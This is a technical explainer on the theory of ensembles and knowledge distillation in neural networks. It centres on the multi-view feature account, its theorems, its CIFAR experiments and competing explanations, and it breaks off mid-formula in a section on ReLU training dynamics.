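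By about step k/(ησ₀^(q−2)), where η is the learning rate, every class has a neuron that responds strongly to one of its features. The multi-view examples then quickly reach a wide margin, and their average loss derivative, summed over all the remaining steps, is at most about k/η. A neuron whose alignment with the losing feature is about σ₀ has an activation slope of only about σ₀^(q−1), so these examples can add at most kσ₀^(q−1) to that alignment. The starting weights are scaled so that σ₀^(q−2) = 1/k, so this amount equals σ₀. The multi-view examples can therefore change the alignment by about its starting size but cannot make it large.

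The remaining examples are the single-view ones that show only the losing feature. With 100 classes, there are one or two per class. Their loss derivative stays large until the network memorises them, which it does through the neurons that have learnt the winning feature. The winning feature is still present in these examples with strength ρ, so those neurons respond to its patches with a slope of about ρ^(q−1). Each gradient step adds some of the noise in those patches to the neurons' weights.

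With 100 classes, q = 4 and ρ = k^(−0.2), the slope on these patches is about 0.06, compared with 0.001 for a neuron that responds to the losing feature at the starting scale of 0.1. Even allowing for the one or two examples per class that share the losing feature, the response to the noise grows about 50 times faster than the alignment with that feature. With 1,000 classes, the ratio is about 250.

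If 1% of the training examples are single-view, the data set has about 25,000 examples. The features take off within about 10,000/η steps, while memorising the single-view examples takes up to 400,000/η steps, or 40 times as long. But only about one example in 200 still pushes the network towards the losing feature, so over that whole period the feature receives about a fifth of the push that made the winning feature take off. This fraction shrinks like k^(−0.2) as the number of classes, k, grows.

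The argument depends on single-view examples being rare. The proof requires at most about k²ρ^(q−1)/s of them, which is roughly 250 in this example, the same number as in the training set. With many more, the gradient toward the losing feature would be larger, and the network could learn that feature too. So the features a network misses are those that few training examples require.

The thought experiment is less clear-cut than the theorem on this point. Its 500 leftover examples of class 1 all contain v₂, while each noise vector appears in only one of them. The push towards v₂ falls to a ninth of its earlier strength, so the network would take roughly nine times as long to learn v₂. It might memorise the examples first, depending on how strong their noise is, which the thought experiment does not specify.

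### Do real networks behave like this?

According to *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022), the multi-view hypothesis is that image datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have a multi-view structure and that standard networks use this structure during training. Allen-Zhu and Li offer two kinds of evidence for the hypothesis.

The more direct evidence is a set of heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's decision. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten ResNet-34 networks independently and drew heat maps for several photographs of cars. Different networks relied on different parts of the same car. The theory predicts this, but a few pictures of one class don't show how common the pattern is, or that a network would fail if its preferred part were missing.

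The other evidence comes from a larger experiment on CIFAR-100. The residual networks used here process an image in three successive blocks of layers. Inside them, the image becomes a stack of channels, each showing where in the image some learnt pattern occurs. Allen-Zhu and Li froze either the first block or the first two blocks of a trained network and used the frozen part's output as the input for new models. They divided the channels into eight groups, trained one new model on each group, and measured the eight models' average accuracy and the accuracy of their ensemble, which averages their outputs. For comparison, they trained eight models, each on all the channels.

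In the table, ResNet-28-2, ResNet-28-4 and ResNet-28-10 are 28-layer networks with 2, 4 and 10 times the standard number of channels.

| Network | Frozen blocks | Channels | Single model, all channels | Single model, one eighth | Ensemble, all channels | Ensemble, one eighth each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 1 | 32 | 76.09% | 70.84% | 80.33% | 78.75% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 2 | 64 | 76.12% | 69.21% | 79.63% | 78.20% |
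| ResNet-28-4 | 1 | 64 | 79.10% | 76.88% | 82.64% | 82.24% |
| ResNet-28-4 | 2 | 128 | 78.53% | 74.93% | 81.84% | 81.74% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 1 | 160 | 81.23% | 80.12% | 84.05% | 83.51% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 2 | 320 | 80.76% | 79.02% | 83.10% | 83.53% |

When ResNet-28-2 has one frozen block, each new model receives only 4 of the 32 channels, and accuracy falls by 5.3 points for a single model but only 1.6 points for the ensemble. The ensemble also loses less accuracy than the single models in the next four rows, and in the last row it gains 0.4 points. Allen-Zhu and Li consider this strong evidence that the data contain several views, even in the intermediate layers, and that an ensemble can collect them.

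A CIFAR image has only three colour channels, and a model that receives four channels from the first block still gets a map of the whole picture, so it can find both wheels and headlights. This makes the small fall in accuracy for single models less surprising. The rows with two frozen blocks are more informative because the new model has only one block left in which to build features. In these rows, the single models lose more accuracy, but the ensembles lose at most 1.4 points.

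In another version of the experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li averaged the channels in groups of eight instead of dividing them among the models. Each model still received the same number of channels. With two frozen blocks, the single ResNet-28-2 models reached 68.85% accuracy, almost the same as the 69.21% of the models trained on separate groups, but their ensemble reached only 72.90%, against 78.20% for separate groups. Since the single models are about equally accurate in both cases, the ensemble trained on separate groups probably does better because its members receive different channels. This suggests that the groups contain different useful information.

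In one place, Allen-Zhu and Li describe the frozen network as shared by all eight models, but in their appendix they mention eight different random seeds for the pre-trained networks. If the frozen networks differed, some of the ensemble's advantage could come from those differences and not from the division of the channels.

The channel experiment supports the claim about the data better than the claim about training. It shows that a model can classify many images from a small part of the available information, and that different parts are useful for different images. But the experimenters chose which channels each model received, whereas in the theory the random starting weights determine which features a network learns. Testing the lottery itself would require measuring how a real network's starting weights align with known features and checking whether those alignments predict which features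 it learns. Neither the heat maps nor the channel experiment does this.

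## Why do ensembles and distillation recover the missing features?

An ensemble averages the outputs of separately trained networks, which can share an architecture and a training set and differ only in their random starting weights. In multi-view data, those weights determine whether a network learns to recognise a car by its wheels or by its headlights. An ensemble of several networks will usually include both kinds, so its average output responds to both features. Knowledge distillation trains one new network to reproduce the ensemble's output, so that network can learn both features.

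### Why independent random starts help

On Allen-Zhu and Li's data, a single network has an error of about 0.5μ because it fails on about half of the single-view examples, which make up a fraction μ of the data.

If each network independently learns one of a class's two features, each with probability 1/2, then K networks all miss a given feature with probability 2^(−K). The ensemble fails on a single-view example only if every member missed the feature the example shows, so its expected error is μ·2^(−K). A class is incomplete when all K networks picked the same one of its two features, which happens with probability 2^(1−K).

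| Networks | Expected error | Incomplete classes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5μ | 100 |
| 2 | 0.25μ | 50 |
| 5 | 0.03μ | 6 |
| 10 | 0.001μ | 0.2 |

With 100 classes, about four in five ensembles of ten networks know all 200 features.

The calculation assumes that an ensemble can classify an image correctly even if only a few of its members have learned the feature it shows. Suppose a car is photographed from the front, and only one of ten networks has learned to detect headlights. That network gives "car" a high score and the other nine give it a low one, so the average is about a tenth of the high score. In a single-view example, the features of other classes have strength at most Γ, so a wrong class averages at most about Γ times the high score. The ensemble is therefore right if Γ is below roughly 0.1. In the theorem, Γ shrinks as the number of classes k grows, so this condition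 holds for large enough k. A majority vote would be less reliable, because the nine networks that haven't learned to detect headlights could outvote the one that has.

The calculation also assumes that both features are equally likely to win. In the earlier example with q = 4 and one feature 10% stronger, the weaker feature wins in about 21% of random starts with 100 neurons per class. All ten networks miss it with probability 0.79¹⁰, or about 9%, and the ensemble's error is 0.05μ, nearly fifty times higher than in the balanced case. With 10,000 neurons per class, the weaker feature wins in only 4% of starts, and the error of a ten-network ensemble rises to 0.33μ. Averaging helps less with wider networks because they agree with one another more often.

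Theorem 2 of Allen-Zhu and Li allows unequal features but requires narrow networks, whose number of neurons per class grows only like a power of log k. The number of networks must also be at least some power of log k. With probability close to 1, the ensemble then classifies every training example correctly and has a test error of at most 0.001μ, about 500 times lower than each member's. The narrow width fits the arithmetic above, since the weaker feature's chance of winning is only guaranteed to be an inverse power of the width, and wide networks could therefore need a very large ensemble.

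### How a soft label teaches the missing feature

The student in knowledge distillation is the same size as each member of the ensemble and trains on the same examples, but with soft labels instead of hard ones. A hard label gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other, while a soft label gives the ensemble's probabilities for all the classes, such as 90% cat and 10% car.

Suppose a student network recognises cats by their ears but not by their eyes, and one training photograph shows a car whose headlights look a little like a cat's eyes. With the hard label "car", the loss derivative falls almost to zero once the wheels give "car" a wide margin. The photograph then does almost nothing to train the cat neurons to detect eyes.

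Some members of the ensemble recognise cats by their eyes, so the ensemble gives "cat" a slightly raised score on a car photograph that contains faint eyes. In the thought experiment with two classes and four features, the ensemble's car and cat scores are in the ratio 2 to 0.1, with the 2 coming from wheels and headlights together and the 0.1 from the faint eyes. The student's scores are in the ratio 2 to 0. To match the soft label, the student must raise its cat score on a photograph it already classifies correctly, and it can do this by learning eyes.

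The two outputs barely differ unless the training procedure magnifies the gap. Suppose the ensemble's scores are 10 and 0.5, and the student's are 10 and 0. After the softmax, the ensemble gives "cat" a probability of 0.0075% and the student gives it 0.0045%. In practice, distillation divides all scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities are 8.5% and 7.6%, a gap about 300 times larger.

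In their proof, Allen-Zhu and Li use a cap as well as a temperature. Every score above log⁴k counts as log⁴k, so a very confident score for the correct class can't crowd out the others entirely. Each training step combines the ordinary hard-label update, with learning rate η, and an extra update for the neurons of every class i:

η′ · E[ max(0, p_i(ensemble) − p_i(student)) · ∇F_i ].

Here p_i is the softened probability of class i, F_i is the student's score for that class, and the average runs over the training examples. The rate η′ is larger than η by a factor that is a power of k. Because of the maximum, the extra update only raises scores and stops once the student's probability reaches the ensemble's.

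As in ordinary training, the gradient ∇F_i contains the activation slope, so the cat neuron whose starting weights align best with the eye feature gets the largest update in that direction. It grows slowly at first and then rapidly, like a neuron that learns a feature from hard labels. The student still has lucky neurons for the second feature, and the soft labels keep the gradient from vanishing before those neurons have grown.

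Soft labels greatly increase the number of useful examples. In the earlier case of 100 classes and 25,000 examples, of which 1% are single-view, hard labels leave only one or two examples per class that still push the network towards the losing feature after the winning one has taken off. With soft labels, images of other classes also contribute, because a given feature appears faintly in about 2.5% of them, or about 625 images. At a strength of 0.4 and with q = 4, each contributes only about a fortieth as much as a full-strength example, but together they are equal to about 16 full-strength examples. Because all 625 images share the feature but each has its own noise, learning the feature is a more efficient way to match the soft labels than memorising noise.

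Theorem 3 of Allen-Zhu and Li covers a student that starts from fresh random weights. With probability close to 1, the student classifies every training example correctly and has a test error of at most 0.001μ, the same bound as for the ensemble. The guarantee holds for at least 90% of the training steps, though any given step could be an exception. The student can reach an error this low only if it has learnt nearly all of the 2k features.

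### Self-distillation as an ensemble of two

In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student. Theorem 4 gives a reason why the student can gain from this teacher instead of just inheriting its errors.

Allen-Zhu and Li train two networks, F and G, from independent random starts. Each learns one feature for nearly every class. They then train F further to match G's output, using only the distillation update. In about half of the classes, the two networks learnt different features, and F learns the second one from G. In the other half, both learnt the same feature, so F learns nothing new. F ends up with about 1.5k of the 2k features and fails on about a quarter of the single-view examples. The theorem bounds its error by 0.26μ, compared with at least 0.49μ for either network before distillation.

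The effect depends on F and G starting from different random initializations. If G were an exact copy of F, their outputs would agree on every example and the update would be zero. The effect also depends on how evenly the two features compete. The theorem assumes that they have almost equal strength in multi-view examples. If one feature won 79% of the time, the two networks would pick the same feature in two thirds of the classes, and the error would be 0.33μ.

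### Results on CIFAR images

Allen-Zhu and Li compared these procedures on CIFAR-100 with the six residual networks from the previous section. They averaged the outputs of the ten runs of each network and also trained the sum of ten networks jointly, as one model. The table shows test accuracy. For the three widest networks, memory limits restricted the joint model to four to six networks.

| Network | Single (mean of 10) | Ensemble of 10 | Sum trained jointly | Distilled from ensemble | Self-distilled |
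|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 73.18% | 79.03% | 78.12% |
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 68.88% | 73.74% | 73.14% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01% | 81.48% | 72.99% | 79.23% | 79.07% |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.03% | 83.18% | 80.53% | 82.67% | 82.25% |
| ResNet-22-10 | 81.17% | 84.33% | 81.59% | 83.71% | 83.26% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 81.83% | 83.81% | 83.56% |

The ensemble beats the single network by 3 to 5 points in every case. A lucky choice of runs can't explain this, because the standard deviation between single networks is at most 0.43 points. Its size doesn't explain it either, because the jointly trained sum is about as large but does no better than one network, and sometimes clearly worse. According to the theory, joint training doesn't help because all parts of the model share one loss derivative for each example, so once any part has learnt wheels,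 the gradient towards headlights fades for the rest as well. The theory doesn't explain why the joint model loses 3 to 4 points in the narrower networks.

The sizes of the gains fit the theory less well. Theorem 3 predicts that the distilled network will match the ensemble, but in practice distillation recovers only 40% (ResNet-34) to 84% (ResNet-16-10) of the ensemble's gain. When features are equally strong, self-distillation should in theory achieve half the gain of full distillation, since it lowers the error from 0.5μ to 0.25μ and full distillation lowers it almost to zero. In the table, it achieves 66% to 93% of full distillation's gain, so something other than the transfer of missing features may contribute to self-distillation.

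Missing features can also explain only some of these networks' errors. Averaging ten networks should remove almost every error caused by a random choice between two equal features, but for ResNet-28-2 it lowers the error only from 23.6% to 18.9%, a reduction of about a fifth.

Allen-Zhu and Li also distilled the same ensemble into ten students with different random seeds, then averaged the students. If every student has learnt nearly all the features, averaging should add little. For ResNet-28-2, it raised accuracy from 78.94% to 80.35%, a gain of 1.4 points, compared with 4.75 points from averaging networks trained on hard labels. Across the six architectures, the gain from averaging students was between a quarter and a half of the gain from averaging hard-label networks. Distillation makes the networks more alike, as the theory predicts, but the students still differ in ways that affect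 accuracy.

### Kernel models and Gaussian data

Ensembles help for a different reason in the neural tangent kernel regime, where random initialization permanently fixes each model's features. Averaging ten such models combines ten sets of features. A larger model trained on all ten sets should do at least as well, but one of the original models can't imitate the ensemble because it lacks the other nine sets.

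Experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li are consistent with this. For a linearised ten-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the best of ten single models reached 69.15% accuracy, the ensemble 73.29% and the jointly trained sum 74.71%. The model distilled from the ensemble reached 68.82%, and the self-distilled one 66.09%. Across nine kernel models, distilling the ensemble never beat the best single model by more than 0.6 points. Self-distillation helped three of the nine, by 0.9 to 2.3 points, so the contrast with ordinary networks is clearer for ensemble distillation than for self-distillation.

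*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) analyzes theoretically what happens when a fixed total number of random features is divided evenly among K models. The lowest possible test error always occurs at K = 1 if one tunes the penalty on the size of the weights. An ensemble of such models can therefore beat a single tuned model only by having more features in total, whereas the CIFAR ensembles of ordinary networks beat joint models of the same total size.

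The multi-view account also implies that ensembles should not help on data without redundant features. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li drew inputs from Gaussians or mixtures of Gaussians and labelled them in ten classes with a small fixed network. They varied the labelling network, the learning network, the share of wrong labels (0% or 10%) and the margin between classes. The ensemble of ten networks rarely did noticeably better than the best single network and was often slightly worse. On one data set, the best single network scored 92.1% and the ensemble 91.7%.

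Comparing the ensemble with the best of ten runs slightly understates its gain, because the best run is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. With standard deviations mostly between 0.3 and 1 point, this could hide a gain of up to about 1.5 points, but not one of 3 to 5 points like those on CIFAR-100. The result shows that different random seeds and a difficult optimisation problem are not enough to make ensembles work. It doesn't show that multi-view structure is what's missing, because Gaussian data differ from photographs in many other ways.

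### Repeated self-distillation

*Revisiting Self-Distillation* tests this account by repeating self-distillation. If a student learns its teacher's features and adds some from its own random start, a second student trained on the first should have more features, and a third more still. The experiments covered three rounds on CIFAR-10 with two architectures, with and without strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. They also varied α, the weight of the hard labels in the training loss. The table shows averages of three runs at α = 0.5. Its last column refers to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method used as a comparison below.

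| Network | Augmentation | Teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No | 95.57% | 95.84% | 95.60% | 95.59% | 96.25% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 97.15% | 97.40% | 97.36% | 97.38% | 97.42% |
| VGG16 | No | 94.39% | 94.50% | 94.26% | 94.16% | 95.02% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 96.19% | 96.49% | 96.36% | 96.39% | 96.61% |

The first round of self-distillation helped in 11 of the 12 settings, but accuracy rose in all three rounds in only two. In the multi-view theory with equal features, each round should halve the remaining error on single-view examples, so a first gain of 0.25 points would be followed by gains of about 0.12 and 0.06. The standard deviations in these experiments go up to 0.17 points, so the test could easily miss such small gains. Allen-Zhu and Li had already reported that repeating self-distillation adds very little.

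A drop in accuracy is harder to reconcile with the theory than a lack of visible gains. Without augmentation, accuracy dropped in the second round in all six settings, by about 0.2 points for ResNet-18. A student that kept its teacher's features and added new ones should not lose accuracy. The multi-view account is consistent with the drop only if each student fails to learn some of its teacher's features. This is plausible, since distillation from an ensemble also recovers only part of the gain, but the theorems don't predict it.

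The same paper reports that an ensemble always outperforms the student distilled from it, whether the ensemble has two members or nine, and treats this as evidence against the multi-view hypothesis. That conclusion seems too strong. The gap contradicts Theorem 3's claim that transfer is nearly complete, but the student also improves as the ensemble grows, as one would expect if larger ensembles have more features to pass on.

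The paper also examines Born-Again Networks, an older method that averages the teacher with the students from successive rounds of distillation. This average was less accurate than an ensemble of independently trained networks, and the gap narrowed as the students relied less on their teachers. Under the multi-view theory, both should cover the same number of features, so this result again points to incomplete transfer. Successive students also produced increasingly similar outputs, which leaves less to gain from averaging them.

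### Flat minima and other explanations

*Revisiting Self-Distillation* proposes flatter minima, rather than missing features, as the reason self-distillation helps. A minimum is flat if small changes in the weights barely change the loss, and other researchers have linked flatness to better accuracy on new data. The paper measures flatness by the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On CIFAR-10, first-round students had lower values of both than their teachers, but later rounds brought no steady decline. Accuracy follows a similar pattern, with most of the benefit coming from the first round.

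However, the paper's results also weaken this explanation. SAM is designed to find flat minima, yet the self-distilled students reached flatter ones. If flatness determined accuracy, the students should have been more accurate than SAM, but SAM beat the first-round students in every CIFAR-10 setting. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%) although its minimum was slightly sharper on both measures. The second student's trace was less than half as large, but its accuracy was lower.

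Other researchers explain self-distillation as the removal of label noise, where the teacher smooths out some of the wrong labels and the student learns from cleaner ones. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) analyses repeated self-distillation for a linear classifier trained on two-cluster data with wrong labels. This setting has no redundant features to choose between, so the multi-view explanation can't account for any gain there. Denoising can't fully explain the gains on CIFAR, though, because nearly all of its labels are correct.

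Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, 2026) argue that distillation speeds up training but does not lead to better models. They prove that it speeds up stochastic gradient descent for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, and give conditions under which it speeds up rank-1 matrix approximation. Their experiments on real data agree with these predictions.

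This directly challenges Theorem 3, which concerns test error, but the two mathematical settings hardly overlap. A generalised linear model has no hidden neurons that could learn one feature and miss another. Allen-Zhu and Li's CIFAR networks had all reached about 100% training accuracy before the comparison, so slow training is unlikely to explain the single networks' lower accuracy.

### Recent tests with data size and features

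*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) compares distillation with label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over the others. Some researchers have argued that distillation, like label smoothing, works as a form of regularisation. In the multi-view account, distillation works because the teacher spreads probability unevenly over the other classes, which indicates which of their features are present in an image. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 when the student sees only part of the teacher's training data.

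| Share of the data | Accuracy with hard labels | Change with label smoothing | Change with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 points | +25.5 points |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 points | +8.8 points |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 points | +2.1 points |

Label smoothing can't replace distillation. The large gains at small data sizes are weak evidence for multi-view learning in particular, since the teacher has seen images that the student has not and can pass on what it learnt from them. Only the last row matches the setting of Theorems 3 and 4, where teacher and student train on the same examples. Lanzillotta and colleagues also find that the internal features of distilled students resemble the teacher's more than those of students trained on hard labels, especially when data are scarce. They describe two lines of earlier work that point the other way. Some experiments suggest that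 the similarities between classes in the teacher's output can't explain all of distillation's benefit. Others find that students often agree with their teachers less than expected, and that closer agreement doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

Kang and Kim (2026) examined features more directly in *What Do Students Learn?*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, 20 with hard labels and 20 as students of a much larger ResNet-152. They extracted the 50 main directions of variation from each network's last hidden layer and grouped similar directions from different networks into shared features. The distilled students shared 170 features with the teachers, compared with only 96 for the networks trained on hard labels, so distillation does transfer features.

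Students used fewer features per image than networks trained on hard labels, the opposite of what the multi-view theory seems to predict. The students used about 60, the hard-label networks about 71 and the teachers about 59. The students mainly dropped features that appear in only a few images. Kang and Kim interpret this as regularisation, in which the soft labels discourage the student from relying on patterns specific to single examples.

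This doesn't refute the multi-view theory. In that theory, a network trained on hard labels must memorise the noise of single-view examples, and the rare features could be traces of that memorisation. The teacher was also one larger network, not an ensemble, so it may not have had complementary features to pass on. A stronger challenge to the theory's data model is that images a network classified with high confidence activated more features than images it was uncertain about. Kang and Kim suggest that telling a beaver from an otter takes several features together, whereas the multi-view model assumes that one is enough for most images.

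Theorists have also applied the data model to other methods. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024), for example, assumes two features per class to analyse FixMatch, which learns from partly labelled data. Such work applies the theory more widely but still assumes the multi-view structure.

### Students that surpass a weaker teacher

Ensemble distillation transfers features from a better model to a worse one, whereas in weak-to-strong generalisation the teacher is the worse model. In experiments published in 2023, Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and the student became more accurate than its teacher. The student can't have copied features that its teacher lacked, so the explanation must differ from Theorem 3.

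*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses such a case with data similar to those of Cao and colleagues. Each input has two signal patches and one noise patch. Easy signals always point in the same direction for a class. Hard signals can appear with either sign, so a linear model can't use them. Some examples contain only easy signals, some only hard ones, and some both. The teacher is linear and guesses at random on the hard-only examples, which make up a fraction p_h of the data, so its error is about p_h/2. The student is a two-layer ReLU network with a fixed second layer, trained on the teacher's predicted classes rather than on soft labels.

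The student learns the hard signals from examples that contain both an easy and a hard signal. The teacher labels these examples correctly using the easy signal, and the student's filters also respond to the hard one. Filters whose starting weights lean towards a hard signal learn it with a positive sign, and those that lean the other way learn it with a negative sign. The random start again determines which filter learns what, but here nearly every filter has something useful to learn.

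This seems to conflict with the multi-view theory, in which a network learns only one feature from examples that contain both. The difference is partly due to the activation. With plain ReLU, an early lead doesn't speed up further growth, so the easy signal doesn't pull far ahead of the hard one. When data are scarce, noise memorisation also supplies most of the margin and keeps the loss derivatives balanced, as in the analysis of Kou and colleagues, so examples with both signals keep pushing the filters towards the hard signal throughout training.

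In this scarce-data regime, the outcome depends on the quantity

n·p_b²·‖ν‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d),

where n is the number of examples the teacher labels, p_b the share with both signals and ‖ν‖ the length of the hard signal. Above one constant, the student's error is close to zero. Below another, it is at least 0.12p_h. In a simulation with p_h = p_b = 0.3, the teacher's accuracy was 85.1%, close to the predicted 85%. With 75 examples, the quantity is about 0.5, and the student did no better than the teacher. With 2,000 examples it is about 13.5, and the student surpassed the teacher.

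With 20,000 examples, the student came close to perfect test accuracy early in training and then got worse. Once it has learnt the signals, it fits the correctly labelled examples, and their loss derivatives shrink. The derivatives stay large for the hard-only examples that the teacher mislabelled, and the gradients from these examples start to undo what the student has learnt. Oh and colleagues prove that stopping early gives a low error, but they only observe the later decline and do not prove it. In a test on modified MNIST digits, the student's advantage was largest with 1,000 labelled examples (2.4 points) and shrank to 0.7 points with 2,500. The student's accuracy had standard deviations between 1.2 and 4 points, so this is weak support.

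Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, account for the student's earlier training, which this model leaves out. Their student is a two-layer network whose neurons already lie mostly within a small subspace of dimension s. This subspace contains the useful direction, but the student hasn't learned the direction itself. They prove that a constant fraction of the neurons for the task align with it after about s^1.5 training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, however large the full input dimension d is. The neurons for other tasks largely keep their features if those tasks have enough neurons.

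The analysis of how the teacher learns includes a counterpart to the take-off law for lucky neurons. The number of examples a neuron needs to find the useful direction scales as its starting alignment to the power −(p − 2), where p measures how hard the direction is to detect. A random neuron's alignment is typically about 1/√d in the full space but 1/√s in the subspace. With d = 10,000, s = 100 and p = 4, pre-training raises the typical alignment of neurons in the subspace from 0.01 to 0.1, which reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of 100.

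A student can also surpass its teacher without learning features at all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves this for linear regression, with a teacher and student of the same kind. The student trains to convergence on m new inputs labelled by the teacher, with no penalty on the size of its weights. Because m is limited, the student can reproduce the teacher only within an m-dimensional subspace, which can retain more of the teacher's signal than of its noise. The student loses the signal if m is too small and inherits the noise if m is too large. In some cases the student outperforms the teacher for two separate ranges of m but not between them. The student's advantage here comes from the limited number of labels, whereas in Theorem 4 it comes from features that a second random start happened to favour.

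## What changes with plain ReLU or when both layers are trained?

With a plain ReLU, one signal and a fixed second layer, all filters align with the signal at the same speed, and even those whose alignment starts with the wrong sign cross zero and catch up. This depends on the data as well as the activation. Here μ and −μ have opposite labels, so they push a filter in the same direction. If they had the same label, they would push it in opposite directions, and the random start would matter again.

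### Opposite signals with the same label

Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, study data whose signal patch is u or −u in the positive class and v or −v in the negative class. This is an XOR ("exclusive or") problem, in which the label depends on whether two signs agree. No linear classifier can do better than guessing, because an input and its negative have the same label and a linear classifier gets only one of them right. They use the network that Kou and colleagues analysed, which has ReLU filters and a fixed second layer. A small share p of the labels is wrong.

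When u and v are orthogonal, a positive-class filter whose inner product with u starts out positive responds to u but not to −u. Correctly labelled examples with the signal u then add some of u to its weights, so the inner product grows. If the inner product starts out negative, the filter responds only to −u, and the examples with that signal add some of −u. Meng and colleagues prove that every such filter's inner product moves away from zero, whichever side it starts on. About half of the filters in the class learn u and the rest learn −u.

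The network needs filters for both directions. It would miss a direction only if all the filters of a class started on the same side, which happens with probability 1 in 512 with 10 filters and about 1 in 550 billion with 40. The random initialization determines each filter's direction, but every filter has a role.

The same filter's inner product with v hovers around zero. When it is positive, the filter responds to v, and the negative examples push the filter towards −v. Once the inner product crosses zero, the filter responds to −v and the push reverses. The proof bounds the inner product's magnitude by about its starting size plus the length of one step.

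Whether the test error is low depends on how n‖μ‖⁴ compares with σ_p⁴d, where ‖μ‖ is now the common length of u and v. Kou and colleagues found the same threshold for a single signal, so XOR data are no harder for this network, apart from constants. The proof requires the cosine of the angle between u and v to be below 1/2. At smaller angles, examples of the other class also push a filter along u, and the proof only bounds their loss derivatives by about twice those of the filter's own class. A separate theorem covers smaller angles but leaves a gap between its conditions for success and failure. In simulations with a cosine of 0.8, the accuracy still changed as predicted.

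*Random Feature Amplification* studies a similar problem, where the positive class has clusters at ±μ₁ and the negative class has clusters at ±μ₂. Its network takes the whole input at once and also has a fixed second layer. Most of the amplification happens in the first gradient step. The initial weights are so small, and the learning rate so large, that this step is longer than the weight vector it updates.

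Suppose a neuron with a positive output weight initially responds to the clusters at μ₁ and μ₂. The first gradient step adds a multiple of μ₁ − μ₂ to its weight vector. In 10,000 dimensions, if the initial weights are negligible next to this update, the vector's cosine with μ₁ jumps from about 0.01 to about 0.7. Later steps lengthen the vector and rotate it until it is orthogonal to μ₂.

Training stops soon afterwards, when the network predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The test error then exceeds the share of wrong labels by at most a term that shrinks like 1/√n. The neurons can find the useful directions in one step only because the noise within a cluster is smaller than the distance from the cluster's centre to the origin. With much stronger noise, they need many steps.

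### How the two layers speed each other up

When gradient descent trains both layers, each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights. Let a be the size of a neuron's output weight, and b the projection of its hidden weights on the direction in which the data push them. With small steps, and while the network's output is still near zero, the two follow

da/dt = κb and db/dt = κa,

where κ measures how strongly the data push. A larger output weight makes the hidden weights grow faster, and larger hidden weights make the output weight grow faster. The sum a + b grows like exp(κt), while the difference a − b shrinks like exp(−κt). The two layers therefore become equal in size, and both grow exponentially. With a fixed second layer, b would grow in a straight line.

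Exponential growth alone does not create lucky neurons, because the ratio between two neurons keeps growing only if their values of κ differ. If κ is the same, the ratio settles to a constant, as it does for the activation with q = 2 when the second layer is fixed.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, give a small example in which κ does differ. The training set has four examples, each with one feature of its own and one feature that all four share. The network has two hidden neurons without an activation function, and all weights start at 0.01. The "bad" neuron receives only the individual features, so it can only memorise. The "good" neuron also receives the shared feature.

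All four examples contribute to the gradient of the shared feature's weight, while only one contributes to the gradient of each individual weight. Calculating the early growth from the gradients gives κ = 0.5 for the bad neuron and 1.12 for the good one. When the good neuron's output weight reaches 0.5, the bad neuron's is only about 0.07. The network then predicts well on a held-out example, which contains the shared feature.

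The bad neuron can reverse this outcome only with a large head start. When Chatterjee and Zielinski started the bad neuron's output weight at 0.1 or 0.2 and left the good one's at 0.01, the good neuron still overtook it. With a larger head start, the bad neuron stayed ahead and the network generalised poorly.

The advantage here comes from the architecture, because only one neuron receives the shared feature. In an ordinary network, every neuron receives the whole input, so any difference in κ must come from the neurons' weights and the examples that activate them.

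### When every neuron grows at the same rate

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, analyse a case in which κ is the same for all neurons. The inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and the target is a linear function, β⟨θ, x⟩, where θ is a unit vector. The network's output is the sum of a_j·ReLU(⟨w_j, x⟩) over m neurons, divided by √m, where a_j is now the signed output weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates both layers after each example to reduce the squared error, with no penalty on large weights.

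A ReLU neuron learns only from the inputs that activate it, but neurons that already point towards θ don't receive a stronger early push than others. Averaged over all inputs, the early push points along θ if the output weight is positive and along −θ if it is negative, whatever the neuron's current angle. This is because the inputs are symmetric. An input x and its negative are equally likely, and a neuron responds to exactly one of them. The target and the input both change sign between x and −x, so either one would push the neuron's weights in the same direction by the same amount.

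Each neuron then follows the pair of growth equations above, with b_j as its projection on θ or −θ. Tsikouras and colleagues call

G_j = (|a_j| + b_j)/2

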